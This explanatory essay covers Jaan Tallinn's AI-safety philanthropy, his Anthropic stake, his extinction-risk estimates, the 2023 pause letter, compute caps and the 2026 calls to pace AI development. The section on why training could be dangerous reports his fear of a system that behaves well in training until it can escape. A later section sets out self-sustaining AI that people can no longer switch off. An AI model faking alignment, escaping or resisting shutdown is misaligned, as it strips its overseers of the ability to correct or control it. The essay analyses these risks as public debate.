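Tallinn's remaining premises are that he gives more when he is richer and that his giving matters most when AI moves fast. Together they make his investments a kind of hedge, because if AI advances quickly, his shares should rise just as safety work becomes urgent. That work does need money. Tallinn distributes much of his through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and he wrote in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that competition for its grants had become "ridiculously contested". A commenter there credited him with helping the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, get started.

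But Tallinn can't give away the gain on an investment until he can sell it. The critic pointed out that the grants listed by SFF grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, yet the fund's evaluators were unable to make some grants they wanted. Tallinn's wealth could apparently have covered more. He said illiquidity and cryptocurrency prices were part of the reason, and admitted that his policy doesn't work too well if very powerful AI arrives very soon. This is a problem for the hedge, because he would have the least time to sell if AI advanced quickly.

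In the worked example, suppose that 12 of the 15 units of good come from donations and 3 from influence. If he can sell and spend only half the gains in time, B falls to 9. At q = 0.95 the harm is 10 units, so the investment is no longer worthwhile.

For years, the size of Tallinn's donations depended on the price of ether, not the value of his AI shares. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he committed to making donations from 2020 to 2024. For the final year, he owed 20,000 times the lowest price of ether, which came to $42 million, and he made $51 million in grants. The pledge then ended, so it doesn't cover whatever he makes from Anthropic.

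Tallinn's investment in Anthropic could now be worth a great deal. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record (Stanciuc, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The shares closed their first week of trading at $88.91 (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026), valuing the company at $1.6 trillion. That is about 1,600 times the valuation Dai remembers from the first round, although each early share has gained less because the company has issued many more since. Forbes.kz credits Anthropic with making Tallinn a billionaire.

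The offering probably gave Tallinn little or no cash. Of the $93.5 billion that investors paid, $91.6 billion went to Anthropic, and Stanciuc names only the seven co-founders as raising money alongside it. Lock-up agreements bar most existing holders from selling for a set period after the listing, though staff and directors other than the founders could sell some shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the later releases, which begin with up to 303 million shares on 15 December and continue in stages over the following year. The schedule doesn't identify individual investors, so it is unclear when Tallinn can sell. He may also have sold some shares privately before the listing.

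Once he can sell freely, he will have to find enough good uses for the money. In the comments on his 2024 overview, a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away his fortune, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. Tallinn said that he had none, that his timelines were uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on". To give away $1 billion in two years, he would have to donate at nearly ten times his 2024 rate.

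## How likely did Tallinn think extinction was, and what did he want done?

In April 2023 Tallinn told Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train AI carried a 1% to 50% risk of a "life ending disaster". It is unclear whether he gave Bartlett the same range in July, but his views had probably not changed much by then. The Future of Life Institute reissued the Labenz interview as *Jaan Tallinn on Pausing Giant AI Experiments* (2023) the day before Bartlett's episode came out.

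### Why training could be dangerous

Tallinn thinks an AI system could become dangerous during training, before anyone uses it, because developers no longer design how it works. In the 1980s, programmers built expert systems by interviewing specialists and writing down their rules by hand, so they could read how the program made a decision. Later, researchers labelled examples and the program learned the pattern from them. Developers now make large language models by training a program on an enormous amount of text, from which it learns whatever helps it predict what comes next.

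A company spends hundreds of millions of dollars producing a mind that nobody designed, examines it, and then tries to make it behave. Tallinn calls this "summon and tame". He thinks it works while the mind is fairly weak, but that with a powerful one, the taming might come too late.

Behaviour is also a poor guide to motives, because training favours systems that act in the right way, and many different motives can lead to the same actions. The case that scares Tallinn most is a system that realises it is in training and behaves as its trainers want until it can escape. He compares training with evolution, which favoured humans who had children but never gave them an understanding of that goal. Instead, they evolved habits that led to children in the conditions of the time, and those habits work much less well today.

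Labenz offered an example of how hard it is to predict what a larger model will do. Researchers had tested whether models could recognise that a good bet was still a good bet after it lost. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got almost every case right. Developers can forecast a model's overall error quite well, because it falls smoothly as they add computing power, but they can't use that forecast to predict which abilities will appear. The example shows only that models can gain unexpected abilities. This one was harmless, whereas Tallinn's fear depends on one being dangerous.

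The AI ability that worried Tallinn most was developing new AI. Anyone who delegates a task gives up some control over the result, and he thought people were already rushing to delegate this one. Once AI could build better AI than any human researcher could, it would create the most capable systems on the planet without human help and perhaps without consulting humans.

### From 7% to "more likely dead than not"

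Tallinn's central estimate was about 7%, the geometric mean of 1% and 50%. He said tenfold increases were arriving every 6 to 18 months and that there was probably room for five or six more before computing power ran out. He concluded that "at that point, we are more likely dead than not."

His central estimate doesn't support that conclusion. If each step has a probability p of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

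| Risk at each step | After 5 steps | After 6 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| 7% | 30% | 35% | 52% |
| 13% | 50% | 57% | 75% |
| 50% | 97% | 98% | 99.9% |

If each step carries a 7% risk, it takes ten steps for disaster to become more likely than not. Tallinn would need to assume a risk of roughly 11% to 13% per step to get the same result in five or six.

Allowing for his uncertainty helps him a little. If the true risk could lie anywhere between 1% and 50%, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average risk for a single step is about 12.5%, because the high values pull it up. But the chance of disaster over five or six steps is only 40% to 43%, because if the world survives the early steps, the risk was probably low all along.

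The slip matters little for policy, because a 30% chance of killing everyone would be reason enough for most of what Tallinn wanted. But it suggests that he thought extinction was more likely than his figures indicated. Earlier in the conversation, he said that if people couldn't constrain these experiments, "then we're just going to die", and called this a fairly confident prediction.

Labenz asked whether the world had just survived a 7% risk with GPT-4. Tallinn wanted to say no, but recognised that he was judging with hindsight. Given what he had known beforehand, he thought it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1%. That estimate is probably the best available clue to why GPT-4 unnerved him more than GPT-3, a question discussed for just over two minutes in Bartlett's episode. He told Labenz that the danger had been an abstract argument about a trend heading for a cliff,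 but that people were now starting to see "the shape of the cliff through the fog", though he allowed that it might be a mirage.

Laboratories have since trained much stronger models without the disaster he feared. This is decent evidence against the top of his range but weak evidence against the middle. If each step had carried a 50% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a one-in-eight chance of surviving three steps, but at 7% it would have had an 80% chance.

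Tallinn has become more reluctant to give a number. In an interview for Manifold in late April 2026, he said he tries not to be explicit about his p(doom), the probability he assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He worries about self-fulfilling prophecies and doesn't want to undermine his own efforts to lower the risk. He did say that if he gave up working on AI risk and spent his time dancing, humanity would be about 80% doomed. Taken literally, this implies that his actual estimate is also very high, unless he thinks his own work greatly reduces the risk.

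That is well above the estimates that alarmed the public five months later. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected several estimates after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The figures aren't directly comparable because Hubinger's covers a decade, Tallinn's 2023 range covers one step in computing power, and Amodei's includes outcomes short of extinction.

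### What the pause letter asked for

The pause letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories couldn't arrange this quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time agreeing on shared safety rules. Semafor described it as a pause on "new research", which is too broad, because companies could still do other AI research, including building smaller models and adapting existing ones.

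Tallinn traced the letter to a call among the institute's leaders on 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release. They knew many people were worried, including some inside the laboratories, and wanted each to know that the others were worried too. *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* describes this as a change of strategy, from calling for debate to calling for a halt. The group wrote the letter quickly, and Tallinn admitted that several more weeks' work would have made it much better. Earlier letters from the institute had drawn a thousand signatures or fewer, but this one drew tens of thousands within days, enough to cause technical problems.

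The claim in Bartlett's notes that Tallinn "initiated" the pause is partly right if it refers to the letter. He told Manifold that the institute had initiated the letter, and he took part in the discussions. He has always said "we" when discussing it, and it is unclear who first proposed the letter or wrote most of it.

### Why six months?

The six-month figure went in and out of the letter's drafts. Tallinn told The Cognitive Revolution that the winning argument was that people would learn something from trying. A successful pause, however short, would show that laboratories could stop. If they refused, it was better for them to have refused a modest request, because after rejecting an indefinite pause they could say that they would have accepted six months. Company leaders had also been saying for some time that they might need to slow down, without saying when, and Tallinn summed up the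 letter's message to them as "how about now?"

By 2026 he was giving a different reason, telling Hsu that the deadline was partly meant to show that no pause was feasible without government intervention. The two explanations are compatible, since companies that reject even a short voluntary pause strengthen the case for a compulsory one. But in April 2023 he still thought the letter might lead to a real pause, and gave each outcome at least a 10% chance. Hindsight may have partly shaped the later explanation.

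Tallinn didn't expect researchers to make AI safe in six months. He thought they would be in a better position by the autumn, after living for a while with systems that could pass for human in conversation. He also thought there was plenty to study in existing models, and mentioned researcher Neel Nanda's list of 200 open problems in working out what happens inside a model. He was also interested in how the Alignment Research Center, a group in Berkeley, tested what models were capable of. Training with such tests at each stage might replace what he saw as blind training runs.

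Labenz pressed Tallinn on what a delay would lead to, asking why anyone should bother if every generation of hardware makes it easier to destroy the world. Tallinn compared humanity to a cancer patient whose prognosis is bad but not hopeless. Life after a cure could be unimaginably better than it is now, so it is worth improving the odds even without a known cure. This is a good reason to want more time, but it leaves open when a pause should end. Tallinn said only that the acceptable risk was above zero, because people already live with a small chance of being hit by a comet.

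Tallinn said the most obvious objection he heard was about China. In 2023 he replied that the serious race was among American companies and that China's government seemed much less willing to let a company release something uncontrollable. He added that international agreements, like those on nuclear weapons, would become more important after about two years. That prediction has held up better than the first part of his answer. In 2026 he counted the Chinese government as one of four players who would decide the outcome, along with the AI companies, the US government and the rest of the world, which he called asleep at the wheel. He thought Chinese officials talked sensibly about AI but found it hard to know what was behind their words.

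Another objection came from Anthropic, whose leaders argue that safety researchers need the most advanced models because some abilities don't appear in older ones. Tallinn called this a genuine dilemma. But he replied that each new training run carries its own risk, and he didn't think anyone had worked out how many generations of models the company could safely go through. He preferred the approach of Conjecture, which was trying to combine weaker models into a system with a more predictable structure.

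A pause could also create a hardware overhang, a topic listed in the notes to London Futurists' *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn*. Chip makers would keep improving their products during the pause, so when it ended, laboratories could make one large jump, which is harder to prepare for than several small ones. The effect would be modest over six months but would grow with a longer pause. Tallinn guessed that within two years about a dozen organisations would be able to train a successor to GPT-4, up from the three he considered the front rank.

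The laboratories he had invested in did not sign. Tallinn recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he appreciated the spirit of the letter but had a reservation, which Tallinn couldn't remember. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed the discussion and said that governments would have to act. No pause followed, and in 2025 the institute initiated another statement, arguing that developers should have broad support from scientists and the public before they build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

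### A cap on computing power

Tallinn told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was impose a compute cap, a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He had been thinking along these lines since at least 2019, when Palladium published an interview with him titled *We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power*.

Tallinn based his case on a comparison with nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes a lot of energy and is hard to hide, but once the material exists, its spread is much harder to control. Training a leading model likewise takes a huge data centre, which only a few organisations can afford, but once the model exists, thieves can copy it. Governments therefore have their best chance to control AI before training begins. Chips are also physical objects from a few suppliers, whereas data and algorithms are easy to share. Tallinn thought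 American export controls on chips had already made the problem easier but were far from solving it.

Reed Albergotti, who wrote the Semafor article, doubted that any regulation could work. He thought people might soon be able to build killer robots with only a laptop, and asked how anyone could stop them. He wanted the US government to hire leading AI researchers and develop the technology itself.

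The objection is strongest against a cap that never changes. Labenz mentioned a recent technique that saved about half the computation in a training run by starting with a small model and enlarging it along the way. Under a fixed cap, halving the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the limit. To offset such savings, regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and eventually it would restrict computers that ordinary people own.

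Tallinn accepted much of this. He cited Yudkowsky's joke that the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point or two every couple of years. But he expected one of the big laboratories to build a dangerous model first, because training an advanced model is much easier in one large data centre than on scattered machines. A cap could therefore deal with the nearest danger even if it eventually stopped working. Albergotti's objection also applies to his own alternative, since a national laboratory couldn't stop somebody with a laptop.

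### The memo and the priorities page

Bartlett and Tallinn spent about nine minutes on what the producers of The Logan Bartlett Show call "Jaan's memo on AI safety". The producers gave no title or link. A page on Tallinn's website sets out his top priorities for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, according to the notes to his 2024 Manifold interview. This page could be the memo, but it was more likely written later, perhaps growing out of the memo, because Tallinn described it in 2025 as more than a year old. A document from before July 2023 would have been about two years old by then.

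The listed policies included liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees, certification of data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch. This programme is much broader than a six-month pause or a cap on training. An off-switch, for instance, would matter after developers had finished training a system.

The critic who challenged his Anthropic investment in 2025 thought the list would put little or no real pressure on companies. He had liked the liability proposal, but believed that industry lobbying had since made such laws harder to pass. He thought labels would inform the public without stopping anyone, and veto committees would give a false sense of security, because companies had repeatedly influenced, restructured or ignored the boards meant to restrain them. He considered the technical measures so complicated that laboratories could comply only as long as it suited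 them. He suggested paying for campaigns against new data centres, which local residents and environmental groups already opposed.

Tallinn agreed that the page was "in bad need of an update" and forwarded the criticism to the people drafting one. The point about committees is hard to dismiss after what happened to DeepMind's ethics board. It has less force against certifying data centres, because inspectors would check buildings and chips rather than rely on a company's goodwill.

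### AI that no longer needs people

In 2026 Tallinn's main argument was about self-sustaining AI, meaning AI that can maintain and improve itself and build its own infrastructure without human help. He asked Hsu's audience on Manifold to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another until it replaces its chief executive. The company would keep developing AI with no people in it. If the rest of the economy were automated too, robots would build and guard the data centres. Data centres would compete with farms for land and displace them, because AI doesn't need food.

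Tallinn thought this exact story was unlikely, since every added detail makes a prediction less probable, but he found it easy to explain. It is also a response to the common suggestion that people could just switch AI off. They can do so now because AI still depends on them for power, chips and repairs. He compared a system that no longer depended on people to Covid, which is still around even though people tried to shut it down.

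This danger is slower than the one he described to Labenz. Competition gives each company a reason to hand over a little more work to machines, so harm doesn't depend on a single training run going wrong. A compute cap might limit how capable the machines became, but it wouldn't stop companies from giving them more to do. Tallinn estimated that the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure and at most $1 billion on safety research. Still, he thought societies could resist this kind of pressure. Companies didn't pursue human cloning, even though it might have been profitable.

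### The calls of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises, and the government could block dangerous training runs. A laboratory with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

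The 2023 signatories asked laboratories to stop voluntarily and saw government action as the fallback. The employees asked for the means to slow down but did not demand an immediate halt. Amodei wants legal obligations from the start. He opposes a general pause, but his waiting period would apply again with each big advance. It would last at most half as long as the pause requested in 2023.

Both 2026 proposals deal with AI that builds AI, which Tallinn had told Labenz was the most obvious threshold to worry about. Amodei would let companies cross it with delays and inspections, but Tallinn told the BBC in December that the process has to stop.
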